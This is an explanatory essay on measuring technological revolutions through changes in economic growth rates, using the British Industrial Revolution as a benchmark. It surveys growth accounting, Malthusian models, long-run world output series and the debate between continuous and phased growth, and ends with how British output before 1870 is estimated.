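# Measuring technological revolutions by changes in economic growth, and the British Industrial Revolution as a benchmark

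## Growth rates and the Industrial Revolution: the background

The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand production to powered machinery and factories. It began in Great Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century and spread to continental Europe and the United States during the nineteenth. Historians commonly rank it and the adoption of farming as the two largest economic changes in human history. People who try to estimate the possible effect of artificial intelligence on the economy therefore often use it as a benchmark, and some define "transformative AI" as AI that would cause a change at least as large.

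The Industrial Revolution is a difficult benchmark because British output per head grew only slowly during the decades known by that name. In *What’s the historical context for Britain’s low productivity growth?* (Economics Observatory), Judy Stephenson of University College London finds no boom in the early phase and dates the take-off in productivity to well after the first factories. Anyone who measures a technological revolution by the growth that came with it therefore has to decide which decades to count and what sort of growth to look for.

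### The inventions and the classic dates

The main British inventions came over more than a century.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1709 | Abraham Darby smelts iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, in place of charcoal |
| 1712 | Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumps water out of a mine |
| about 1764 | James Hargreaves builds the spinning jenny, on which one worker spins several threads at once |
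| 1769 | Richard Arkwright patents the water frame, a spinning machine that runs on water power |
| 1769 | James Watt patents the separate condenser, which greatly cuts the coal a steam engine burns |
| 1779 | Samuel Crompton combines the jenny and the water frame in the spinning mule |
| 1784 | Henry Cort patents puddling, a way of making wrought iron with coal |
| 1785 | Edmund Cartwright patents a power loom |
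| 1825 | The Stockton and Darlington Railway opens |
| 1830 | The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opens |

These are dates of first use or of patents, and wide use came later. Most British ironmasters kept using charcoal for forty years after Darby, and Watt's engine had no commercial use until 1776.

According to Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, the idea that these changes amounted to a revolution dates from the 1780s, when the new cotton mills caught the attention of people in Britain. They could see from the trade figures that imports of raw cotton and exports of finished cloth were rising, and they marvelled at the machines. In 1789 the journalist William Combe wrote of "a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain" and attributed it to Arkwright's machine, which let one water wheel spin more than 4,000 threads at a time. Steam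 joined cotton as a symbol of progress during the wars with France. Free traders then praised the mills and reformers attacked conditions inside them, but both agreed that something sudden had happened in the late eighteenth century. Friedrich Engels called it the "industrial revolution" in 1845.

The Oxford historian Arnold Toynbee drew these views together in lectures that appeared in 1884, after his death. In *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England*, he said that before 1760 "none of the great mechanical inventions had been introduced". This is too strong, since Darby's iron and Newcomen's engine were both about fifty years old by then, but 1760 remained the usual starting date. The closing date comes mainly from T. S. Ashton, whose short history of 1948 had the years 1760–1830 in its title, which are also the years of George III's accession and George IV's death.

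Other historians date the start differently. *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, a guide for students, notes that Ashton himself saw the pace quicken after 1782, that W. W. Rostow put the "take-off" in the 1780s, and that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole moved the start back to the 1740s.

The classic dates for the Industrial Revolution, 1760 to 1830, were not based on measurements of economic growth. Hardy points out that the traditional account rests on trade figures and the best-known machines, and that it fits the area around Manchester much better than Birmingham, where industry was older. Nobody in Toynbee's day had a usable series for national output, or even a count of the population for the eighteenth century. Toynbee records that there were no official population returns before 1801, and that a proposal for a census in 1753 failed because its opponents thought it a threat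 to English liberty.

### Output per head and its growth rate

The usual measure of what a country produces is gross domestic product, or GDP. CORE Econ's *History’s hockey stick*, part of a free economics textbook, defines it as the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Only final goods count, so the flour that a baker buys is not counted separately, because the price of the bread already includes it. Work inside the household counts only if someone sells the result, but for the distant past, historians also put a money value on things people made for themselves, as Our World in Data's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020) explains.

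Output per head is GDP divided by population, adjusted for changes in prices. Because it is an average, it does not show how income is distributed. If everyone in a group earns $5,000 a month, and half of them then rise to $9,000 while the other half drop to $1,000, the average does not change. GDP also leaves out free time. This is a serious omission for a study of technology, because output per head rises when people work more days in the year, even if nobody has invented anything.

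The growth rate is the percentage change in a year. An average annual rate over a longer period has to allow for compounding, since each year's growth builds on the last. CORE Econ's *Measuring economic growth* gives the example of China, where GDP per head rose by 814% between 1960 and 2010. A constant growth rate of 4.52% a year would produce that rise, far less than the roughly 16% found by dividing 814% by fifty years.

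A more vivid way to express a growth rate is the time that income takes to double. If income grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles after T years, where

(1 + g)^T = 2, so that T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and for a small growth rate g, the natural logarithm of 1 + g is close to g. The doubling time is therefore about 69.3 divided by the percentage growth rate, and most people round 69.3 to 70.

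Small differences in annual growth have large effects over time. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts growth in Britain's output per head at 0.34% a year between the 1690s and the 1830s, and at 1.11% a year between the 1830s and the 1860s. Income doubles in about 204 years at the slower rate and about 63 years at the faster one. Over a century, the slower rate raises income by 40%, and the faster one triples it. But in any single year the gap between them is less than one percentage point, smaller than the effect of a bad harvest, so people living through the change could hardly have noticed it.

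The rule is less accurate at high growth rates. At 30% a year, it gives a doubling time of 2.3 years, but the exact figure is 2.6. It also assumes steady growth. At 4.52% a year, China's income per head should have doubled in about fifteen and a half years from 1960, but CORE Econ reports that the first doubling took 22 years and the second took 13.

### Faster growth and higher levels

A chart with a linear vertical scale is a poor guide to whether growth has sped up. An income of 100 that grows by exactly 1% a year gains 1 in the first year, but almost 20 a year three hundred years later. The line looks flat for a long time and then shoots upward, so readers may look for an event that caused the bend, even though the growth rate never changed.

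Economists avoid this by plotting long series on a ratio, or logarithmic, scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal percentage changes. Each step up the axis might be a doubling, from 500 to 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Steady growth then appears as a straight line, a steeper line means faster growth, and a lasting upward bend means a real acceleration.

A logarithmic scale also makes it easier to tell a higher level of income from a faster trend, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a new canal network raises a country's output by 10% over ten years and has no further effect. Growth runs about one percentage point above normal for that decade and then returns to its old rate. The country is permanently richer, but its long-run growth rate has not changed. On the chart, the line ends up higher and continues at the same slope as before.

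England after the Black Death is the standard historical case of a one-time rise in income. The plague arrived in June 1348 and, according to figures used by Our World in Data, cut the population from 4.8 million to 2.6 million in three years. The survivors gave up the worst land and farmed the better land. Average income, in modern money, rose from around £800 a year in the mid-1340s to nearly £1,200 by the end of the century, then levelled off. A historian with data for only those fifty years might well have concluded that growth had accelerated. Distinguishing a one-time rise from a new trend requires a long run of data from both before and after the change.

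### Growth accounting and the residual

If output grows, it may be because people are using more workers, more machines or more land, or because they are getting more out of the same ones. Growth accounting is a way of dividing the total between these. Write Y for output, K for capital (buildings, machines and the like), L for labour and R for land, and let Δ mean the change over a year. Then

ΔY/Y = α ΔK/K + β ΔL/L + θ ΔR/R + ΔA/A.

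The weights α, β and θ are the shares of capital (profits), labour (wages) and land (rent) in the cost of production, and they add up to one. The last term is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). Broadberry uses a longer version that also allows for schooling and the number of days people work.

Subtracting the growth of labour from both sides gives the same equation per head, on the assumption that the workforce grows in line with the population:

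Δy/y = α Δk/k + θ Δr/r + ΔA/A,

where small letters stand for amounts per head. An invented example may help. Let the weights be 0.6 for labour, 0.2 for capital and 0.2 for land, which is about what Broadberry uses for Britain before the 1830s if one counts schooling with labour. Output grows by 2% a year, the workforce by 1%, capital by 1.5%, and land not at all. The inputs account for 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 points of growth, so TFP growth is 1.1%. Output per head, meanwhile, grows by 1%. More capital per head adds 0.1 points and TFP adds 1.1, but each person has 1% less land to work with every year, and that takes away 0.2.

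Economists calculate TFP as the residual left after accounting for the other terms, because they cannot observe it directly. The economist Moses Abramovitz, whom Broadberry quotes, called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance". If the inputs are well measured, a positive residual shows that an economy is getting more from them, but not why, since better machines, better-run workshops and wider markets all raise it. Measurement errors can raise it too. If a historian misses that people had begun to work more each year, the extra output is counted in TFP and looks like technical progress.

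The residual can also understate technology's contribution. If a better engine makes it worth building more mills, the new mills count as a contribution from capital, even though nobody would have built them without the engine. Clark (2024), in *The Industrial Revolution*, argues that faster productivity growth in England raised income per head by much more than the productivity gain itself, because it led people to accumulate capital. He still regards the change in productivity growth as the most important thing about the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, is far more sceptical of the measure. He argues that GDP, and so any TFP figure derived from it, misses much of the benefit of new and better products, and he warns economists against "TFP-fetishism". He is writing mainly about the digital economy, which he contrasts with the "wheat-and-steel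 economy" that GDP was meant to measure. His objection is weaker for 1800 than for today, but it still applies because gaslight and railway travel were also new products.

### The Malthusian economy

The loss from land in the example above is small, but in the theory that Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, published in 1798, it was enough to cancel all progress in living standards. In a Malthusian economy, land is fixed, so output per head falls as the population grows. Population also responds to income. When people are better off, more children are born and fewer people die.

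CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick* gives the example of a farming country with 1,500 farmers, each producing 500 kg of grain a year, which is just enough to keep the population steady. A better plough raises this to 600 kg. Families grow, the same land has to support more people, and output per farmer falls until there are 2,100 farmers producing 500 kg each. Total output has risen by 40%, from 750 tonnes to 1,050, but output per head is back where it started.

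English wages between the thirteenth and the seventeenth centuries fit the pattern fairly well. On an index with the 1860s at 100, the same chapter puts wages at 61 in the 1280s, when the population was just under five million. After the plague cut the population to 2.3 million, the index rose to 96 in the 1490s. By the 1610s the population had recovered to 4.7 million and the index had fallen to 57.

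Not everyone accepts that England was caught in this trap. Broadberry finds that output per head, unlike wages, did not fall back to its old level as the population recovered, and concludes that the country was escaping Malthusian limits long before the Industrial Revolution. Much of the disagreement depends on working time. The wage records give pay per day, so if people worked more days in the year, their yearly income could hold up while the daily wage fell. The wage series therefore seems a poor measure of output per head. But if people kept up their income by working longer, stable income is weaker evidence of progress, because they were still feeling the pressure on land.

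Technology can improve even in a completely Malthusian economy. Mokyr describes the outcome as a race between rising productivity and diminishing returns to labour, and the growth-accounting equation shows how much productivity growth is needed to offset those diminishing returns. If land has a weight of 0.2 and capital keeps pace with population, population growth of 1% a year reduces output per head by 0.2% a year. TFP growth of 0.2% a year offsets this exactly. Technology could then improve steadily for a century without any change in output per head.

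The agricultural or Neolithic revolution is the one earlier change that historians compare with the Industrial Revolution. People moved from hunting and gathering to growing crops and keeping animals, first in the Middle East more than ten thousand years ago and later, independently, in several other parts of the world. An acre of crops feeds many more people than an acre of hunting ground, and the population rose enormously, but it is doubtful that the average farmer lived any better than the average hunter had. If the Malthusian account is even roughly right, farming's effect on growth would appear in population and total output, and hardly at all in output per head.

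## Counting one revolution for each acceleration in world growth

Farming raised the number of people far more than it raised their incomes, so anyone who wants to put farming and industry on one scale has to use total output and not output per head. Several researchers have therefore looked for technological revolutions in estimates of gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries, over thousands or even millions of years. The simplest way to read such estimates is to allow one revolution for each acceleration, which takes four steps:

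1. Build a series for world output that goes back as far as possible.
2. Find the dates at which the growth rate rose and then stayed higher.
3. Attach a technology, or a group of related technologies, to each date.
4. Size each revolution by dividing the new growth rate by the old one.

The rule allows comparisons between centuries because growth is always expressed as a percentage a year, whereas a plough and a steam engine have no natural unit in common. It also avoids the need to decide whether the loom mattered more than the locomotive, a judgment required when counting revolutions by their technologies. Because the higher growth rate has to last, the rule excludes one-time gains such as the rise in English incomes after the Black Death.

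### De Long's estimates of world output

Nobody measured world output before the nineteenth century, so its earlier growth is difficult to estimate. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per head. The population figures came from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993): 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 425 million in 1500 and 900 million in 1800. For income, De Long used the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, which then began in 1820.

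De Long estimated average income before 1820 from population growth, on the Malthusian assumption that population had always grown faster when income was higher. Maddison's data showed this pattern for the world between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head, in 1990 dollars.

Before 1820, then, the output series mostly reflects population. This matters little if most people lived near subsistence, but it means the series provides no independent evidence about income. Maddison later published world figures for earlier dates, which allow a check. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that Maddison has income per head falling from $467 in AD 1 to $453 in 1000, then rising to $566 by 1500. De Long's method instead gives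 a large rise in the first thousand years, from $404 to $494, and hardly any in the next five hundred.

The population figures are weak too. De Long notes that the various authorities agree closely, but says this shows only "that they are the same". Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, explains that they agree because most authors adjust older figures. Many take theirs from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which itself draws on estimates made decades earlier. For the period before 10,000 BC, McEvedy and Jones relied partly on the population density of modern gorillas.

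De Long's preferred series also includes an adjustment for new goods that greatly affects the dating of the Industrial Revolution. He estimated that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and so, "somewhat arbitrarily", he multiplied the growth of income per head since 1800 by a further factor of four. Spread over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. World output grows by 0.62% a year between 1750 and 1800 in both versions, but between 1800 and 1850 it grows by 1.45% a year with the adjustment and 0.75% without it. Most of the acceleration around 1800 in the preferred series therefore comes from an assumption. Roodman rejects the adjustment, arguing that goods also became better and more varied before 1800.

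### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tested whether a few periods of steady growth could reproduce the preferred series. He calls such a period a growth mode, and suggests that of the thousands of large changes in economic history "only a handful are fundamental". The estimates below come from the web version he revised in May 2000. A heavily revised version from October 2000 has the same general structure, but some of its numbers differ. For example, it puts the doubling time of a possible next mode in days rather than weeks.

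Hanson first tried a sum of exponentials:

Y(t) = c₁ 2^(t/T₁) + c₂ 2^(t/T₂) + …

Y is world output at time t, each T is the doubling time of one mode, and each c sets how large that mode was at the start. The faster modes begin as a negligible part of the total and later overtake the slower ones, as if an old economy and a new one existed side by side without affecting each other. The growth rate of the total is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their size, so even in this model the growth rate does not jump.

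His second version joins the modes with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists normally use to describe how easily one input can replace another. For an old mode X and a new mode Z,

Y = (X^a + Z^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. If a is large, output equals the larger mode, so growth switches suddenly when the new mode overtakes the old one. As a approaches zero, the change from one growth rate to the other becomes slower.

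| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Begins to dominate (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Begins to dominate (CES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions fit the data closely, with an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES version. In the CES version, growth under farming is about 246 times as fast as under hunting, and growth under industry is about 144 times as fast as under farming. Hanson then uses these ratios to forecast a further mode.

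Neither version contains a step between 1760 and 1830. The sum needs a mode that starts in 1730 and has a 58-year doubling time. Hanson can't link this mode to any technology, so he labels it "??" in his table, and he suspects it only serves to make the transition slow enough. Applying the rule literally would mean counting an unexplained revolution that began more than thirty years before the spinning jenny, and then a second revolution in 1903.

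The CES version does without the unnamed mode by stretching out the change from farming to industry. Hanson's estimate of a for this transition is 0.094, against 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming. The growth rate of the whole economy in this model is

g = w g_new + (1 − w) g_old, where w = Z^a / (X^a + Z^a).

With Hanson's values, world growth is 0.8% a year in 1760, 1.4% in 1830, 2.6% in 1900 and 5.7% in 2020. Industry's weight w reaches a tenth in about 1806 and nine-tenths in about 2234, so the classic Industrial Revolution is only part of a transition lasting more than four centuries. Growth rises more in the seventy years after 1830 than in the seventy years before.

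So one version has two revolutions since farming and the other has one, and the two fit the data almost equally well. Hanson prefers the CES version, but the sum did much better when he refitted both using only data up to 1900. The sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold increase in the data. The CES version predicted 22-fold growth and put the arrival of industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. The estimated doubling time hardly changed, from 6.3 years to 6.4, and Hanson concludes that the growth rates are more reliable than the dates.

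Even so, a doubling time of 6.3 years is hard to accept as a measurement, because it means growth of 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never reached. The fastest five-year stretch in De Long's preferred series, with the allowance for new goods included, is about 5.9% a year. Hanson explains the gap by saying that the world is only halfway through the transition. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* gives two possible sizes for the Industrial Revolution. The growth rate is about sixty times that of farming with the observed doubling time of fifteen years, or 150 times with the six years that the model is supposed to be approaching.

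The size of the farming revolution is no more certain, because it depends on a growth rate for hunters estimated from very few numbers. For the distant past, Hanson replaced De Long's population figures with newer ones, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million in 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which is exactly the doubling time in the sum version. Roodman found that the source for the half-million figure seems to contain an arithmetical error. Its assumed area and population density give 9.65 million people, not half a million. With that figure, the population would have fallen by more than half before farming began, and there would be no steady growth among hunters to compare with growth under farming.

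Dividing one growth rate by another also favours early revolutions, because even a tiny increase can multiply a near-zero growth rate many times. By that measure farming was the bigger change, multiplying the growth rate by 246, compared with 144 for industry. But farming added less than 0.08 percentage points to annual growth, while industry added, or will add, about 11.5.

Identifying the accelerations also takes judgement. In De Long's preferred series, world output did not grow between AD 1 and 400, more than doubled between 400 and 1100, and then shrank by a fifth by 1300. Hanson treats such movements as fluctuations around the farming mode, with a period of roughly 500 to 1,500 years, although a seven-century upswing would pass most tests for a lasting change.

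Hanson infers, "though only weakly", that the technology behind industry was the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, rather than steam or cotton. He looked for activities that were already growing at the new rate while still small, and found that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. This is a reasonable way to connect a technology with a growth mode, but it relies on matching doubling times, and many small things grow fast.

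### A continuous curve

Alternatively, growth may have sped up gradually rather than in steps, with the economy growing faster because it was larger. Hanson tried a curve of this kind, a hyperbola, but it had an average error of 10% and fitted much worse than his sum of exponentials. The comparison favors the sum, though, because it has eight free parameters (a starting size and a doubling time for each of four modes), while a simple hyperbola has at most three.

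Kremer supplied a theory for the curve. Its main premise is that ideas are nonrival, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everybody else. If each person has the same small chance of a useful idea in a year, a population twice as large produces twice as many, and everyone benefits from all of them. TFP growth is then proportional to population P, say q × P. In a Malthusian economy better technology results in more people, and if land has a weight of θ in production and capital keeps pace, population grows 1/θ times as fast as TFP. Putting these together gives

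ΔP/P = (q/θ) × P.

The central prediction of Kremer's model is that the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, and he found that this held for most of history.

Kremer also had a test that does not require a long time series. Among societies with no technological contact, those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This is good evidence that population size matters for invention, but it does not show whether world growth rose smoothly, because other factors could have held growth back for a time.

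The general form of the curve is

growth rate = s × y^B,

where y is the size of the economy or the population, s is a constant, and B says how strongly growth responds to size. Kremer's prediction is the case in which B is 1.

| B | Growth rate when y doubles | Time for the next doubling | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | same as the last | steady exponential growth |
| 0.55 | up by 46% | 68% of the last | infinite after about 3.2 times the first doubling time |
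| 1 | doubles | half of the last | infinite after twice the first doubling time |

Suppose the first doubling takes 100 years. If B is 1, the next ones take 50 years, 25 years and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. If B is 0.55, they take 68 years, 47 years and so on, and fit into about 315 years. Any B above zero produces this kind of growth, called superexponential, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and announced that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of his research, Roodman (2020) says he thinks they chose a Friday the 13th as a joke.

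Roodman's technical paper is the most careful attempt to estimate B. He reports that Kremer's own regressions gave 1.03, or 1.22 for data up to 1960, but objects that they treat random shocks as having no later effects. A plague or a lucky invention that changes the size of the economy also changes its later growth. Roodman built these shocks into the growth process itself, using mathematics that financial economists developed for share prices. For world output since 10,000 BC, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Other choices of dates give values between 0.43 and 0.63, and steady exponential growth fits far worse. A rougher calculation in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a similar result. It finds that a doubling of the world economy multiplies the yearly increase in output by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which corresponds to a B of 0.5 to 0.75.

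On a suitably scaled chart of Roodman's curve, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like what he calls "gentle ripples". If the curve is right, growth accelerates a little with every doubling, so there are no separate accelerations to count and any dividing line is the historian's choice. There is also little to explain about dates. When Roodman ran his model forward from 10,000 BC many times, growth exploded before 3000 BC in one run and had still not done so by AD 5000 in others, purely because the shocks differed.

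But the curve does not fully account for the Industrial Revolution, as Roodman's own test shows. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the range the model predicted. He tested 1870 and 1913 in the same way, and output in both years was also above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row would be very unlikely if the old pattern had continued, and Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

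### The slowdown since about 1960

Growth has since departed from the curve in the other direction. In the equation above, the growth rate at any time is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. Roodman's median estimate for the year it does so is 2047. The table compares this simplified curve, without shocks or depreciation, with estimated growth. The estimates up to 1990 come from De Long's series without the adjustment for new goods, and the last one comes from Roodman's data.

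| Period | Estimated growth of world output, % a year | Curve with B = 0.55, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1750–1800 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1800–1850 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 1900–1950 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1960–1970 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

World growth was well above the curve in the 1960s and well below it after 2000. The shortfall is more serious than it looks in the table, because growth in this model depends on the size of the economy, not the date. World output rose from about $8.4 trillion in 1960 to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. That is just over three doublings, which should have roughly tripled the growth rate, but the rate fell.

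Much of the reason is that rising incomes no longer drive population growth. Kremer's theory depends on prosperity producing more people, who then produce more ideas. According to Roodman, the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, even as the world became much richer. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Meanwhile, output per head in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady rate, about 1.7% a year in the United States since 1820.

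Hanson's modes fit this period no better. In the CES version, growth should have been climbing towards 11.6% a year throughout. His fifteen-year doubling time, or 4.7% a year, fits the later decades of the twentieth century fairly well, but output took nineteen years to double from 2000 to 2019.

Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended, and he does not claim to know whether this one will. The counting rule does not account for slowdowns, even though growth that stays lower for half a century, while output doubles three times, is as lasting as many of the accelerations the rule would count. The slowdown also makes the size of the Industrial Revolution depend on when it is measured, since the "new" growth rate was about 5% a year in the 1960s and below 4% after 2000.

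### Garfinkel's case for distinct phases

The strongest criticism of the continuous curve came from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and Garfinkel asked whether it had already been speeding up for thousands of years, as Kremer's theory requires, or whether slow growth gave way to fast growth in a single transition.

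Garfinkel found almost no evidence of a long acceleration. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeological datasets, which use radiocarbon dates to track regional populations, are better grounded but fit the theory slightly worse. He also ran a regression on the standard population figures from 10,000 BC onwards. With data up to 1700, his estimate of B lay between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, and it did not become clearly greater than zero until he included data from about 1750.

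Garfinkel's positive case for distinct phases draws on economic history. Britain had a tiny share of the world's people when it industrialised, while China, with about thirty times as many, saw very little technological progress in the same period. This counts against the theory that large populations drive invention, although Kremer's model is about the world as a whole, and the world was in contact by then. Growth also seems to have had different sources before and after industrialisation. Earlier societies grew mainly by clearing land, spreading new crops and widening markets, and they depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. Garfinkel thinks these differences are too deep for one equation with constant parameters to cover ten thousand years.

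Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing the wrong value. Garfinkel had concentrated on whether B was equal to 1, but growth is superexponential, and leads to infinity if it continues, whenever B is greater than zero. Evidence against a value of 1 is therefore evidence against Kremer's version but not against Roodman's value of 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Roodman conceded that accelerations might well come in episodes, but he knew of no simple theory that would produce this. Roodman's technical paper makes a related criticism of Hanson's model, which adds together growth modes that were all present from the beginning. Taken literally, the model implies that the forces behind the Industrial Revolution were already at work in humans' ape-like ancestors two million years ago.

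Garfinkel's regression can be used against both sides. Its range of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes Kremer's value of 1. The range includes zero, which would mean steady growth before the Industrial Revolution, but its upper end is so close to Roodman's 0.55 that it can hardly rule that value out, even before we allow for errors in the population figures.

Those errors are large enough to reverse the result. In Kremer's series, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from AD 1 to 1500, which looks like an acceleration long before industry. If the true population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, which is a slowdown. An error of that size is quite possible, since the database that Roodman uses to gauge uncertainty gives a margin of error of plus or minus 75% for AD 1.

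In a long response to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too poor to count as evidence. He still preferred the continuous curve, because a history with separate jumps needs more parameters. He also argued that the better data since 1500 show growth rising gradually, which fits badly with a series of steady growth modes. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look just as gradual, especially as potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World a single large boost at about the same time.

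The evidence from before 1500 cannot settle whether world growth moved through distinct phases or followed a continuous curve. The data since 1500 count against sudden steps, but they are consistent with either a long transition between two phases or a continuous curve. In both cases world growth rises over several centuries, with no sharp break between 1760 and 1830, so the choice between them matters less for the Industrial Revolution than it might seem. Britain was too small for a change there to have had much effect on world output in those decades, so British figures are the place to look for any acceleration that belongs to the classic Industrial Revolution.

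## How British output before 1870 is estimated

Western European governments began to publish national accounts only around the time of the Second World War, so historians have had to estimate earlier British GDP themselves. They can add up all output, all spending or all incomes. The three totals should be the same, because whatever a country produces is also somebody's purchase and somebody's income, but in practice they differ. People in Britain were more than twice as rich in 1800 as in 1400 according to the output estimates, but no richer according to the income estimates.

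Most economic historians now estimate total output by adding up what each part of the economy produced. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues did this in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), estimating the output of farms, industry and services for each year across six centuries. Their series covers England until 1700 and Great Britain (England, Wales and Scotland) after that. It leaves out Ireland, which was much poorer and held over 30% of the United Kingdom's people before the famine of 1846.

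### Farm output

For crops, the calculation is a multiplication:

output of a crop = total sown acres × share of those acres under the crop × net yield per acre.

The net yield excludes grain kept for seed and the oats and pulses that working animals ate. *The Size of the Medieval Economy* (Broadberry, 2024) gives 12.75 million acres of arable land in England in 1290. About 36% of it lay fallow, leaving 8.19 million acres under crops.

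The yields come from manorial accounts for 1270 to 1492, probate inventories for 1553 to 1720, and farmers' own account books from 1720. An official called the reeve drew up the manorial accounts for the lord's own farm, or demesne. Probate inventories listed what farmers owned when they died. No farm appears in every year, so a plain average would move whenever a fertile farm entered or left the sample. Broadberry and his co-authors therefore ran a regression with one term for each farm and one for each year, and took the year terms as the national trend. They also weighted the data by region, because most surviving medieval accounts come from large church estates in the south and east.

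For livestock, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues multiplied the number of animals by the share that gave each product and by the yield per animal. They assumed, for example, that 90% of cows gave milk and that farmers slaughtered about a quarter of their sheep each year. In *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (2010), the working paper that preceded the book, they call the livestock calculation more speculative than the one for crops.

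The manorial accounts stop sixty years before the inventories start, and the book's authors call the gap a "statistical Dark Age". They filled it by working out how much food people would have wanted to buy. The economic historian Robert Allen had developed an equation for this purpose, which Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (2021), sets out as

ln c = α₀ + α₁ ln(P_A/P) + α₂ ln(P_N/P) + β ln y.

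Here c is the farm produce each person consumes, y is real income per head, P_A is the price of farm goods, P_N is the price of everything else, and P is the general price level. The coefficients are elasticities, which give the percentage change in consumption for a 1% change in a price or in income. Allen used −0.6 for the price of food, 0.1 for other prices and 0.5 for income. With these values, a 10% rise in income raises food consumption by about 5%, and a 10% rise in the relative price of food lowers it by about 6%.

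The elasticities for England are estimates from the years on either side of the gap, with real wages used to represent income. The farm output figures for 1492 to 1553 are therefore predictions from wages and prices, and can't be used as an independent check on the wage evidence.

### Industry and services

Few people before 1700 recorded industrial output, and hardly anyone recorded the output of services. Researchers therefore had to estimate each activity from something that should have risen and fallen with it.

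| Activity before 1700 | Evidence for its output |
|---|---|
| Woollen cloth | Wool produced, less wool exported |
| Tin | Receipts from a tax on the metal |
| Iron | Number, capacity and working dates of blast furnaces |
| Leather | Hides from farm animals |
| Food processing | Farm output |
| Building | Population and town growth, plus cathedral and abbey projects |
| Books | New titles in English |
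| Overseas trade and shipping | Wool exports, shipping tonnage and distances sailed |
| Domestic trade | Farm and industrial output, adjusted for the share that went to market |
| Finance | The stock of money compared with national income |
| Housing and domestic service | Population |
| Government | Tax revenue |

Some of these are good measures. The crown had first claim on English tin and taxed it carefully, so the tax receipts follow production closely. But the estimates assume that housing and domestic service grow in line with population, so their output per head never changes. Because these two made up two-thirds of the service sector in 1500, the estimates could not show much growth in medieval services per head even if there had been some.

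Estimates of industrial output after 1700 start from an index by the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley and add newer series, including one for iron. The evidence is better after 1700 because more trades have records of actual production.

### Weights and population

Combining the three sectors requires weighting each by its share of the value of total output. The weights for 1841 come from an input-output table, which records what each industry bought from the others and so how much value it added itself. For earlier years, the weights come from multiplying each sector's output by its prices to find its value at the time. This was repeated at intervals of roughly fifty years, and the results were linked into one index.

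| Year | Agriculture | Industry | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1381 (England) | 45.5% | 28.8% | 25.7% |
| 1700 | 26.7% | 41.3% | 32.0% |
| 1759 (Britain) | 29.7% | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| 1801 (Britain) | 31.3% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| 1841 (Britain) | 22.1% | 36.4% | 41.5% |

Industry's share of the total fell between 1759 and 1801, although industrial output grew faster than output in either of the other two sectors. Broadberry attributes the fall to new techniques that made industrial goods cheaper. A sector that innovates quickly can therefore lose share because its prices fall.

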